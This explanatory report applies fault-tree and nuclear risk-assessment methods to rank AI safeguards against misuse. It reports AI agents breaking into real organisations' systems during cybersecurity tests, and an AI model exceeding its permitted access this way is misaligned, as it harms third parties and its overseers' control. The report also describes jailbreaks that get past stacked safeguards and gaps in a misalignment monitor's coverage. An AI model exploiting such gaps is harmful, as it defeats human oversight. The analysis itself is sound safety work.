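Jackson and colleagues report that current AI risk models usually set these correlations to zero by assuming that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption "is rarely justified". They expect an AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, to be good at evading detection too, so an attacker's success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly with the number of parameters, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

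The four-safeguard tree has six pairs of safeguards. Splitting refusal training, the classifier and monitoring into two parts each raises that to twenty-one, so a more detailed tree rests on more assumptions of independence. When three safeguards share an AND gate, even knowing every pairwise correlation would not determine the probability that all three fail. With failure probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and no correlation between any two, that probability could be anything from zero to 0.02. If the analyst knows nothing about the correlations, it could be as high as 0.1. The tree gives 0.006 because it assumes full independence.

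Analysts can model the dependence explicitly, but they then need more estimates. Touzet and colleagues find that published risk estimates tend to overlook dependencies. They review tools such as Bayesian networks, which make the probability of one event conditional on others. Jackson and colleagues caution that the added parameters may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling the dependence.

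Reliability engineers often use a simpler method, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, cites this literature in examining whether such safeguards fail independently. A single beta factor works well for two identical pumps. For safeguards as different as refusal training and a classifier, the analyst has to decide which one it applies to, because a beta factor of 10 per cent gives a shared-cause failure probability of 0.03 when applied to refusal training and 0.01 when applied to the classifier.

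### Evidence that safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around a language model and found that they did not fail independently. Combining the results for individual safeguards understated how often attacks got past all of them. Much of this dependence arose because some harmful requests get past any safeguard more easily than others. The tests used small, old models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

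Dependence of this kind is hard to draw in a fault tree because no single event causes it, so there is no shared-cause event to add. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to get past the safeguards and half are hard. Refusal training fails on 50 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, and the classifier fails on 18 and 2 per cent. Their overall failure rates are still 30 and 10 per cent, and within each half the failures are independent. But both fail on 4.6 per cent of requests, while the AND gate, which multiplies the overall rates, gives 3 per cent.

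Software engineers ran into the same problem earlier, when Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote the versions. Those versions shared a substantial number of failures too. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable, which would matter to a developer who uses one language model to check another.

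Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testers usually attack each safeguard with prompts designed to beat that safeguard. Such tests can show that one prompt gets past the refusals and another gets past the classifier, but the AND gate requires the probability that a single prompt gets past both. They note that the separate results don't put a limit on this probability, so multiplying them may give a figure that is too high or too low.

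### What a developer's description leaves open

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the safeguards against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a monitor for the model's own unauthorised actions.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's own responses | Declines disallowed requests |
| Topical classifiers | All conversations | Pass content on the covered subjects to the safety reasoner |
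| Safety reasoner | Content that a classifier has flagged | Blocks high-risk responses |
| Activation classifiers | Higher-risk uses | Read the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful |
| Account enforcement | Accounts that reach risk thresholds | Reviews, restricts or bans them |
| Misalignment monitor | Codex, ChatGPT and one of the programming interfaces | Looks for unauthorised actions by the model and can stop the conversation |

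Some gates follow from the system's description. Content goes to the safety reasoner if any topical classifier flags it, so the first tier fails only if all its classifiers miss, which is an AND gate. The two-tier system fails if the first tier misses the content or the reasoner misjudges it, which is an OR gate. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, this arrangement saves computing because a reasoning model is too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything.

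An analyst could easily mistake the two tiers for two independent layers. Suppose the classifier in the running example has a first tier that misses 4 per cent of dangerous content and a reasoner that misjudges 6.25 per cent of what it sees. The OR gate gives a failure probability of 0.1, as before. Mistakenly using an AND gate would give 0.0025 and lower the top-event probability from 0.009976 to 0.00415. The FV of refusal training and monitoring would drop from 0.60 to 0.04 and that of weight theft would rise from 0.40 to 0.96, so weight security would look like the only safeguard worth improving.

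The gate for account enforcement is harder to determine. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach thresholds in its monitoring systems and uses "a variety of signals" to assess them, but the public description does not give the mix. If the signals all come from the classifiers, enforcement resembles the monitoring with an FV of zero for a single request. If some come from elsewhere, enforcement adds a partly independent barrier.

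Refusals depend in turn on how accounts are assessed. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. A malicious user who has avoided suspicion therefore faces the standard boundary, so refusal training is more likely to fail when account monitoring has already failed. The analyst would need two failure probabilities for refusal training, one for each kind of account, instead of the single 0.3 in the example.

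OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". This gives some reason to expect fewer shared failures, but an analyst would need a measured correlation to fill in the formula, and the description of the training does not include one. The activation classifiers and the topical classifiers also pass content to the same reasoner, so a jailbreak that gets past the reasoner could defeat both routes. The system card is a public summary of an internal report that contains details useful to attackers, so OpenAI may know more about these shared failures than it has published.

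The correct gate for a safeguard can differ between products because its coverage differs. OpenAI does not run the misalignment monitor on Astra in its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer Responses interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the model's work, so harm may occur before it intervenes. A fault tree that put this monitor under an AND gate for every product would overstate its ability to stop harmful actions.

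Published test results also do not show which gates to use. When OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, the model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, which suggests that refusal training has a failure probability of 0.085 against prompts like these. OpenAI also tested the model and safeguards together, found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and added mitigations. To choose between independent layers and a shared cause, an analyst would need to know how many of the remaining 8.5 per cent of prompts also get past the classifiers and the reasoner.

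## How leaving out a pathway changes every score

Even if the analyst gets every gate right, the tree may lack a pathway. The top-event probability is then too low, because another input to the OR gate at the top can only add risk. Adding a pathway that involves none of the safeguards already in the tree lowers all their scores but keeps their order, while adding one that involves only some of them can change the order.

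### A pathway that meets none of the safeguards

One such pathway is the employee, mentioned earlier, who switches the safeguards off for a friend. Call this event E and give it a probability of 0.02. It joins the OR gate at the top of the tree, and the top-event probability rises from 0.009976 to

0.009976 + 0.02 − (0.009976 × 0.02) = 0.029776

The existing minimal cut sets are as likely as before, so each FV is multiplied by 0.009976 / 0.029776, or 0.335. The classifier's FV falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and weight theft's from 0.40 to 0.13.

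RAW shrinks in a similar way, except that the shrinking applies to the part of RAW above 1. If e is the probability of the added pathway and Q′ is the new top-event probability, then

- FV′ = FV × Q/Q′
- RAW′ − 1 = (RAW − 1) × (1 − e) × Q/Q′

Refusal training's RAW drops from 2.4 to 1.5. Its Birnbaum importance is multiplied only by 1 − e, so it falls by just 2 per cent.

A developer choosing among the four original safeguards would still choose correctly. Halving the failure probability of refusal training, the classifier or monitoring removes just under 0.003 from the top-event probability, with or without E. But the developer would expect that improvement to remove 30 per cent of the risk, when it would remove only 10 per cent. The ranking also omits E, which would be at the top. E has an FV of 0.67, and preventing it would remove twice as much risk as making all four safeguards perfect.

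Including the missing pathway changes the scores but not their order, so it matters more to anyone who compares scores with a fixed cut-off. Refusal training and monitoring both had a RAW above 2, and both fall below 2 once the pathway is included. A much less likely pathway would have been enough for refusal training, since one with a probability of 0.004, the same as weight theft, brings its RAW to just under 2.

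### A pathway that only monitoring can block

With E removed again, suppose the developer gives some customers, such as security researchers, accounts approved for sensitive work. On these accounts, the model answers requests it would normally refuse, and the classifier lets the answers through. Monitoring still looks for suspicious patterns of use. Let T be the event that a malicious user gets hold of an approved account, with probability 0.03.

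The new minimal cut set is {T, A}, with probability 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, the same as {R, C, A}. The top-event probability rises to 0.01577. Monitoring is in both of these cut sets, while refusal training and the classifier are only in {R, C, A}.

| Event | FV, original tree | FV, E added | FV, T added | RAW, original tree | RAW, E added | RAW, T added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
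| C, output classifier fails | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| A, account monitoring fails | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| W, weights stolen and used | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 100 | 34 | 63 |
| The added event | – | 0.67 | 0.38 | – | 34 | 12.9 |

Monitoring now scores higher on FV than refusal training and the classifier, which it tied with in the original tree. Halving its failure probability removes about twice as much risk as halving either of theirs. Its Birnbaum importance was half the classifier's and is now slightly higher, at 0.059 against 0.058. The classifier still leads on RAW, but monitoring would overtake it if T's probability were above about 0.036.

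The algebra is the same as for the shared jailbreak, which also left monitoring as the last barrier. But an analyst who tested the refusals and the classifier would find at least some shared jailbreaks, but not T, because on an approved account both safeguards work as the developer intended.

Leaving out a pathway gives a lower bound on the risk but not on the scores. Leaving out E makes every safeguard's FV too high, while leaving out T makes monitoring's FV too low and the others' too high.

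### How nuclear regulators treat missing pathways

Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach to uncertainty in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the large model of fault trees and related diagrams that describes a plant. It distinguishes completeness uncertainty from two other kinds that come from limited knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers fed into the model. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something, such as how a pump seal behaves when it loses cooling.

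Some omissions are known. A plant may have no model for earthquakes, or for periods when the reactor is shut down. Analysts may have skipped a failure because they thought it negligible, or because there is no agreed way to model it, as with ageing equipment and the effects of how a plant is organised. Other omissions are unknown and need different treatment, because nobody can estimate the size of something they haven't thought of.

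When an operator knows that the analysis omits something, they can first try to show that the omission doesn't matter to the decision. Sometimes a qualitative argument is enough. For example, a plant in the middle of a desert can ignore avalanches. Otherwise the operator makes a rough estimate, usually a deliberately pessimistic one. The most pessimistic kind, a bounding analysis, uses the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood, for instance by assuming that any fire in a room destroys everything there and that nobody puts it out. If the estimate is small enough, the operator can leave the item out.

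Drouin and colleagues give numerical limits for "small enough". An analyst may drop an accident sequence if it contributes less than 1 per cent of the estimated core damage frequency from that hazard, and all the dropped sequences together must contribute less than 5 per cent. The second limit takes precedence. Without it, an analyst could divide a serious sequence into fragments that each fall below 1 per cent and discard them all. Fine splitting reduces FV in the same way, by dividing one contribution among many events.

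The limits control the error in the total better than the error in a ranking. Suppose an analyst applied them to the four-safeguard tree and dropped pathways that made up 5 per cent of the risk and that only monitoring could block. The correct FV would be 0.62 for monitoring and 0.57 each for refusal training and the classifier, a small gap where the original tree shows a tie.

Screening by size can distort RAW more, since a pathway may be small only because a good safeguard blocks it. Suppose that one time in ten a malicious user could find an employee willing to switch off the safeguards, but a second employee has to approve the change and wrongly does so once in a thousand times. The pathway has a probability of 0.0001, just under 1 per cent of the total, so the analyst drops it and the approval rule disappears from the ranking. If the developer then abolished the rule, the top-event probability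 would rise to 0.109, giving the rule a RAW of 10.8, higher than the classifier's. Drouin and colleagues warn of the same problem with tornadoes. An operator may have ruled them out because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reasoning no longer holds if someone moves a barrier for maintenance. Drouin and colleagues require operators to recheck earlier screening for each new decision.

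A pessimistic estimate can instead make a safeguard look less important than it is. If the analyst cautiously gave E a probability of 0.1 when the true figure was 0.02, the classifier's FV would be 0.06 instead of 0.20, although the total would err on the side of caution. Drouin and colleagues say that conservative estimates exaggerate some contributors and can mask others, which limits their use in decisions that rely on relative importance. They add that analysts cannot simply sum importance scores calculated separately for different hazards, and must integrate the models first.

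An operator who cannot show that an omission is insignificant has two main options, at least where the Commission has endorsed a standard for modeling the missing item. The operator can extend the model or narrow the decision so that the omission doesn't affect it. If the model lacks fires, for example, the operator can restrict a proposed change to equipment that doesn't help limit fire damage. A developer whose tree lacked the approved accounts could similarly use the scores to choose between refusal training and the classifier but leave the monitoring budget unchanged, since monitoring may be blocking pathways that the tree doesn't contain.

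None of this works for unknown omissions. Drouin and colleagues rely on other methods for those, such as safety margins, which leave room for risks that nobody has calculated. The first edition of the same guidance, the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), lists more ways to address unquantified risks: monitoring performance, limiting the scope of a plant modification, and taking compensatory measures.

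### How AI risk models choose their scenarios

Analysts of AI risk face a much larger set of possible pathways and must discard most of them before they begin. Murray and colleagues describe a scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, they get 560 combinations from a five-level scale of attackers, ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states, official lists of critical infrastructure, and a list of attack types. They prune these by historical prevalence and plausibility, then look for the scenarios in which AI would make the most difference and check their choice with cybersecurity experts.

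The companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ends up with nine scenarios, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state. Nine out of 560 understates the coverage, because the study groups similar targets and one scenario can represent several combinations. Still, six of the nine concern the same group of targets, those with money or valuable data, and none concerns transport or emergency services, which form their own group in the study's scheme. The selection rules are also qualitative, with nothing like the 5 per cent limit on what the discarded scenarios may add up to.

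The authors say they often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, and that covering more of the risk with the same accuracy would take many more models. Narrowing can change priorities, as in their model of criminals who break into companies and sell the access. Buyers can use stolen passwords in several ways, but the model includes only ransomware attacks. The omitted uses all start with the same theft, so a defence against password theft is worth more than the model implies, relative to one that only limits the damage from ransomware. Password theft is in the same position here as monitoring was when T was missing from the tree.

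A leak term is a standard way to account for unmodeled pathways. It is an extra input to an OR gate, with its own small probability, that represents every cause the analyst left out of the tree. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that the leak term is important, but they set it to zero for simplicity and say they do not claim to have included every path.

A leak term would only partly solve the problem for a ranking. At the top of the four-safeguard tree, a leak of 0.02 would have the same effect as E, because the analyst would be assuming that the unknown pathways bypass every safeguard. To allow for pathways like T, the analyst would need another leak lower down, where monitoring still applies. An unknown pathway could meet any combination of the three online safeguards, or none of them, which makes eight possibilities. The analyst would have to guess a probability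 for each, and those guesses would determine the ranking.

Jackson and colleagues report on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed AI risk models. One suggestion was that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack types. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system are even harder to map because they have no historical precedent.

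Whether an estimate is a lower bound depends on what else the model leaves out. The nine cyber models omit AI safeguards and any new defences victims might adopt, and they assume attackers can fully use the AI system's capabilities. These omissions raise the estimates, while the missing scenarios lower the total. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. If every scenario required such access, this factor would belong to every minimal cut set and have a Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance of 1, whatever its probability, so the models would show that safeguards matter but not which ones.

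Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound poorly suited to setting risk thresholds or assuring safety, but potentially adequate for comparing interventions and prioritising mitigations. The four-safeguard example supports the second use if the missing pathways resemble E, because the existing safeguards keep their order. If the missing pathways resemble T, the priorities are wrong too, and analysts cannot tell from the size of the lower bound which case applies.

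### AI agents that reached real systems during tests

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios and could miss others, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. In December 2025, they argued that this bias might be justified over the following 12 months because novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to an investigation published in August by the evaluation organisation METR. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents show that a pathway of this kind exists, but not that novel scenarios make up a large part of the total risk.

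The four safeguards in the example would have done little about this incident, though this is an inference and not a finding of either source. No malicious customer was involved, so there was no suspicious account to close, and nobody had to steal the weights. A classifier that checks answers to customers would not necessarily be running during an internal test. The risk on this pathway depends on how well the developer isolates the test and how quickly someone notices that an agent has left it, and the tree includes neither.

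The top event, "A malicious user obtains and uses dangerous help from the model", requires a malicious user, so the analyst would not have found this pathway by adding more branches. If the analyst broadened the top event to "the model contributes to serious harm", escapes from tests would become another input to the OR gate. If none of the four safeguards applied to escapes, all four FV scores would shrink together, as they did with E. But refusal training might also make the model less likely to attack real systems during a test. It would then be on both pathways and move ahead of the classifier and monitoring on FV.

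## The case for common modelling rules and whole-safeguard scores

Nuclear engineers have known for decades that importance scores shift with the way an analyst splits events, joins them and picks pathways, and they still use the scores. They defend this by pointing out that analysts score each component as a whole, however many basic events describe it, and build their models to shared rules that outside reviewers can check. Differences in how analysts draw the trees then mostly stop affecting the scores. The remaining disagreements are about how the plant works, and engineers can often settle those by examining it.

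US regulators also rely less on importance scores than a ranking of safeguards would. In a letter of February 2000, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said the best way to make risk-informed decisions is to calculate how each option changes the risk itself, such as the frequency of core damage. It saw a role for importance scores where that calculation is difficult. Its example was special treatment, which a Federal Register notice (2004) describes as extra requirements that give greater assurance that equipment will work in conditions such as an earthquake. Nobody quantifies how much these requirements lower the risk, so engineers sort equipment into categories by importance and then decide how to treat each category.

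AI developers are often in the same position. If a developer can estimate how much a new classifier would reduce the failure probability, it can put that figure into the tree and calculate the change in the probability of the top event. But when it is deciding which safeguard should get more staff or more frequent testing, it usually has no such estimate and may want a ranking.

### Scoring everything that a decision affects

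Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) warned in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that single-component scores bear no simple relationship to group scores. As a result, they argued, some common scores are not realistic measures of how sensitive the total risk is to a change in its inputs. In a passage that Borgonovo quotes, they recommended putting all the basic events for a component's affected failure modes into one group and scoring the group. Which events belong in the group depends on the decision. A developer considering retiring the output classifier needs one score for the cipher and fragment tricks together, while a developer considering patching only the cipher trick needs the score for that event alone.

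Scoring a safeguard as a whole gives the same RAW and FV whether or not an analyst splits it into parts, provided the parts combine to the same failure probability and affect the top event only through that safeguard. The chain rule needed the second condition too. In the weighted-average formula behind that rule, Q(1) and Q(0) depend only on events outside the safeguard, so the split leaves Q(1), Q(0) and Q unchanged. Setting every part to "failed" gives Q(1), and setting every part to "perfect" gives Q(0), whatever gates join the parts. RAW, which is Q(1)/Q, therefore stays the same. FV does too, because at least one minimal cut set containing a part occurs exactly when the safeguard fails and the rest of one of its old cut sets also occurs.

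Refusal training, for example, had RAWs of 1.4 and 1.6 for its parts when it was split into two steps. With both steps set to "failed", the top-event probability is 0.02392, and dividing by the baseline of 0.009976 gives the original RAW of 2.4. With both set to "perfect", only weight theft remains, at 0.004, so a perfect safeguard would remove 59.9 per cent of the risk. FV is slightly higher, at 60.1 per cent, because it also counts attempts in which someone steals the weights as well, and perfect refusal would not prevent harm in those.

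Among basic events, weight theft ranks fourth, first or seventh on FV, depending on how the analyst splits the online safeguards. When the analyst scores whole safeguards instead, it ranks last of four in all three trees.

Fixed cut-offs make grouping more important. A safeguard that fails once in 200 attempts, with an FV of 0.02 and a RAW of 5, counts as highly significant under the cut-offs in the committee's letter, because its FV is above 0.005 and its RAW is above 2. If an analyst instead lists five equally likely ways to defeat it, any one of which is enough, each has an FV of 0.004 and a RAW of 5. Each falls below the FV cut-off, so a developer who screened events one at a time could relax the defences against all five. Scored as a group, the five still have an FV of 0.02 and count as highly significant.

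### A procedure for adding up the parts

NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry, turned this idea into a procedure in a draft guideline for sorting plant equipment. The analyst adds up the FVs of all the basic events that describe a component and takes the highest of their RAWs. The guideline gives a worked example for a valve with six basic events:

| Basic event for valve A | FV | RAW |
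|---|---|---|
| Fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| Fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| Closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| Valves A, B and C all fail to open from a common cause | 0.004 | 54 |
| Valves A and B fail to open from a common cause | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| Valves A and C fail to open from a common cause | 0.0006 | 4.9 |
| Whole valve | 0.01082 | 1.7 alone, 54 with common causes |

No single event for valve A has an FV above 0.005, but the valve's total FV is more than twice that. The guideline applies a RAW cut-off of 2 to failures of the valve alone and 20 to common-cause failures, because a common cause disables two or more pieces of equipment at once. Valve A qualifies on both its total FV and its common-cause RAW, and either would have been enough.

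Adding FVs works here because the valve's failure modes are alternatives. For a safeguard split into steps, the procedure would get both scores wrong, giving weight theft an FV of 0.80 instead of 0.40 and a RAW of 10.6 instead of 100. Many AI safeguards divide into steps more naturally than a valve does. An analyst should therefore recalculate the tree, once with the whole safeguard failed and once with it perfect, instead of combining the scores of its parts. For a tree with a dozen events, this takes seconds.

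### Cut-offs and the expert panel

The committee did not claim that grouping solved everything. Its letter gives three limitations of importance scores:

- Analysts usually score components one at a time, although some decisions affect many at once, and a group can be significant when none of its members is.
- The scores depend heavily on the scope and quality of the risk model. An incomplete treatment of fires, shutdown periods or human performance distorts them.
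- The cut-offs vary between applications, some operators give more weight to one score than another, and nobody knows how these choices relate to the frequency of core damage.

Valve A shows how much the third limitation can matter. It is significant under NEI's criteria. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) cites other thresholds, an FV of 0.01 and a RAW of 2, and the valve's FV of 0.0108 is only just above the first. Under the cut-offs in the committee's letter, the valve passes with a RAW of 54 but fails with a RAW of 1.7, so its category depends on whether common causes are counted. The 2008 paper also argues that once analysts account for uncertainty in the failure probabilities, a component belongs to a category only with some probability. It proposes calculating that probability by sampling the inputs many times and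 counting how often the component clears the threshold.

Regulators therefore leave the final sorting to an expert panel. The federal rule that the guideline implements requires the panel to have members who know risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the soundness of the panel's decision mattered most. The committee wanted the panel to understand the limits of its chosen method and to see sensitivity analyses, the results of alternative approaches and the effect of each on the calculated risk. The committee was not surprised that some operators had stopped using importance scores and were instead choosing equipment from the combinations that are sufficient to prevent an accident.

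The industry guideline adds two further checks that would help with the four-safeguard tree. The first is for pessimistic estimates that mask everything else. If a deliberately cautious estimate of internal flooding dominates the total risk, for example, the analyst calculates the scores with and without flooding, and a component qualifies if it passes either time. If a developer had cautiously put the chance of an employee switching off the safeguards at 0.1, leaving that event out would bring the classifier's FV back from 0.06 to 0.60. The second check addresses the committee's first limitation. After sorting, the analyst tests how the total risk would change if the treatment of all the low-ranked equipment changed together. This would reveal the combined effect if a developer had relaxed twenty small defences because each looked negligible.

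### Rules on how much detail to include

Grouping removes the effect of extra detail, but it can't supply detail that the analyst left out. If two pumps draw power from the same supply and the tree has an event for each pump but none for the supply, regrouping the events won't show that losing the supply stops both pumps.

Guidance on level of detail mostly addresses this problem. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) defines level of detail as the resolution at which a model represents the plant. It requires at least enough detail to capture the dependencies built into the design, such as shared support systems and reliance on the same operator action. Beyond that minimum, both it and the *Fault Tree Handbook* advise matching the detail to the decision and the available data. The teaching text *Fault tree analysis* gives a rule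 under which an analyst with failure records only for whole valves should stop at "valve failure" rather than model the housing, stem and actuator separately.

These rules let two competent analysts stop at different levels of detail. The difference is harmless as long as both have reached the minimum detail the rules require, because that minimum keeps the gates correct, and scoring each component as a whole keeps any further splitting from changing the scores.

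Other rules cover which pathways to consider and how models are checked. The 2020 guide lists hazards for analysts to survey so that they don't accidentally omit a significant one, and it allows a simpler analysis of many minor ones. Two engineering societies publish detailed standards for the models, and qualified outside reviewers compare each model with the standard and record the model's strengths and weaknesses. NRC staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. Following the guide is one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, and an operator may propose another.

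There is some evidence that the system works, and that it took a long time to develop. In 2003 K. N. Fleming interviewed NRC staff and industry representatives for the advisory committee. His report, the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, describes a wide consensus that risk-informed regulation had improved safety and reduced the burden on operators. The interviewees also complained that, 28 years after the Reactor Safety Study, risk models were still incomplete in scope and level of detail. The two societies issued their joint standard in 2009. Fleming relied on interviews, case studies and his own experience, which can show that practitioners valued the models but not that the rankings were right.

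### Whole-safeguard scores for AI

Developers could adopt the arithmetic of grouping at once, since it works the same way for AI safeguards as for valves, but agreeing on what counts as one safeguard is harder. In the running example, the classifier's two tiers, the fast filter and the reasoning model, together have an FV of 0.60. An analyst who treats them as two safeguards gets 0.24 for the filter and 0.38 for the reasoning model, and weight security, at 0.40, moves ahead of both. A valve has a tag number, and the federal rule makes operators sort entire systems, so they can't pick out convenient components. AI developers have no equivalent list of parts. Even so, under Cheok and colleagues' principle the decision being made determines the group, so the right figure is 0.60 for a budget that covers both tiers and 0.38 for a plan to retrain the reasoning model.

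Some events belong to more than one safeguard. NEI's procedure counts a common-cause event in full toward every component it affects. With the shared jailbreak in the tree, refusal training and the classifier would always get the higher FV of about 0.71, even when neither team's planned improvement would stop the jailbreak. One safeguard can also appear in several events, as when a developer runs the same classifier on two products. Retraining the classifier then changes both failure probabilities together. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* recommends modelling this as a change to the shared parameter. RAW is not defined for parameters, so the paper scores them with FV and the differential importance measure.

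A safeguard may also support another safeguard. The classifier blocks dangerous answers, and in one version of the tree it also supplies the flags that account monitoring depends on. The nuclear guideline has a cautious rule for equipment that serves two systems, such as a length of cooling-water pipe that runs through a ventilation unit. The pipe is significant if it scores high in either system, and analysts can't classify it as unimportant until they have examined both. A developer could apply the same rule to the classifier.

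Other events belong to no safeguard on the list. When a malicious user gets hold of an approved account, the failure is in the developer's customer vetting, which a ranking of the four safeguards would leave out. The guideline calls for a new function to hold unassigned equipment, and the developer would likewise add customer vetting as a fifth safeguard.

Grouping events by safeguard does not correct a tree with the wrong gates or a missing pathway. Wrongly joining the classifier's two tiers with an AND gate, or leaving out the approved accounts, distorts whole-safeguard scores as much as single-event scores.

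*Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Zhu, 2004) shows that simplifying a fault tree by removing events with low importance scores can make a risk estimate misleading. Zhu studied a proposal to let a pump in a three-pump cooling system stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Two of the common-cause failures that link the pumps had fairly low FV and RAW, but a model without them greatly underestimated how much the proposal would raise the frequency of core damage.

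For gates and pathways, then, the argument depends on common rules and on reviewers who can enforce them, and the nuclear rules are specific to particular types of plant. The 2020 guide covers only light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Other designs have a separate trial guide with somewhat different definitions, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, and some of the guidance on applying it is still being developed.

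Among AI harms, common rules look most achievable for cyberattacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE, records what intruders have done in real attacks. It sorts their behaviour into tactics (such as gaining a first foothold), techniques (such as phishing) and sub-techniques (such as phishing with an attachment). Murray, Quarks and colleagues used it to break the attacks in their cyber risk models into steps. If two teams agree to break attacks down only as far as techniques, they will start from the same list of possible events. The catalogue also lists defences against each technique, which helps an analyst decide which events to group under which safeguard.

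Even so, the groups would overlap, because one defence often works against several techniques and one technique often has several defences. The list also doesn't determine which gates the tree should use. An intruder whose phishing fails may log in with a stolen password instead, so an analyst has to judge whether blocking a technique stops the attack or only diverts it.

Most other AI harms have no shared list of comparable standing. ATT&CK grew out of a long record of intrusions, but there are too few incidents of AI systems escaping their developers' control to compile a similar list. Each team that models such a harm has to write its own steps, and reviewers have no agreed standard to check them against.

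## The dispute over how detailed AI risk models should be

When there is no shared list of attack steps, AI risk modellers have to decide for themselves how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue for dividing some parts of a model finely, but they also describe the drawbacks. Participants in a 2026 workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues were more doubtful about detail. Malcolm Murray is the first author of the SaferAI method and a co-author of the workshop paper, so the two positions don't come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

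The SaferAI method has six steps. The modellers choose which scenarios to model, then break each one into quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Next, they pick indicators of what an AI system can do, which for now means benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, they use repeated random sampling to combine the answers into a range for the expected harm.

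Murray and colleagues divide the chance of success most finely. They work backward from the harm, much as in a fault tree, and expect to learn the most about the relative effects of mitigations from this part of the model.

### What finer steps gain and lose

Murray and colleagues argue that experts are less accurate when they give one broad probability, because they have to weigh several things at once. They separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, for example, because AI could both tempt new people into crime and speed up existing criminals. Small steps also match benchmarks better, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. And a model with separate steps can show where mitigation would matter most, unlike a single overall probability.

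They ran one small test of whether an expert can judge numbers at this level. They gave a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. So one expert could spot wrong numbers for individual steps, but the test did not compare his judgement of small steps with his judgement of broad ones.

Murray and colleagues concede that splitting can also make a model less accurate. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can answer from a general sense of how often such attempts work, which covers routes that nobody has listed. Once the modellers list the routes, any they forget count as impossible. Suppose intruders actually get in 30 per cent of the time, but the model includes only phishing (15 per cent) and a flaw in a public server (10 per cent). If the two are independent,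 the model puts the chance of a break-in at 23.5 per cent. Leaving out routes, like leaving out the employee who switches the safeguards off, makes the listed defences look more valuable than they are.

Estimates for narrow steps may also be inconsistent with one another, because experts may picture different attack methods at different steps. Suppose phishing gets intruders into a network 40 per cent of the time but leads to administrator rights in only 10 per cent of those cases, or 4 per cent overall. A server flaw gets them in 10 per cent of the time and leads to administrator rights in half of those cases, or 5 per cent overall. An expert who pictures phishing when estimating entry and a server flaw when estimating administrator rights gives 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, which matches neither method. Averaging the two methods at each step gives 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 per cent, which is still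 higher than the overall figure for either method. Murray and colleagues avoid mixing experts by drawing all the numbers in each sample from a single expert, but one expert can still switch methods between steps.

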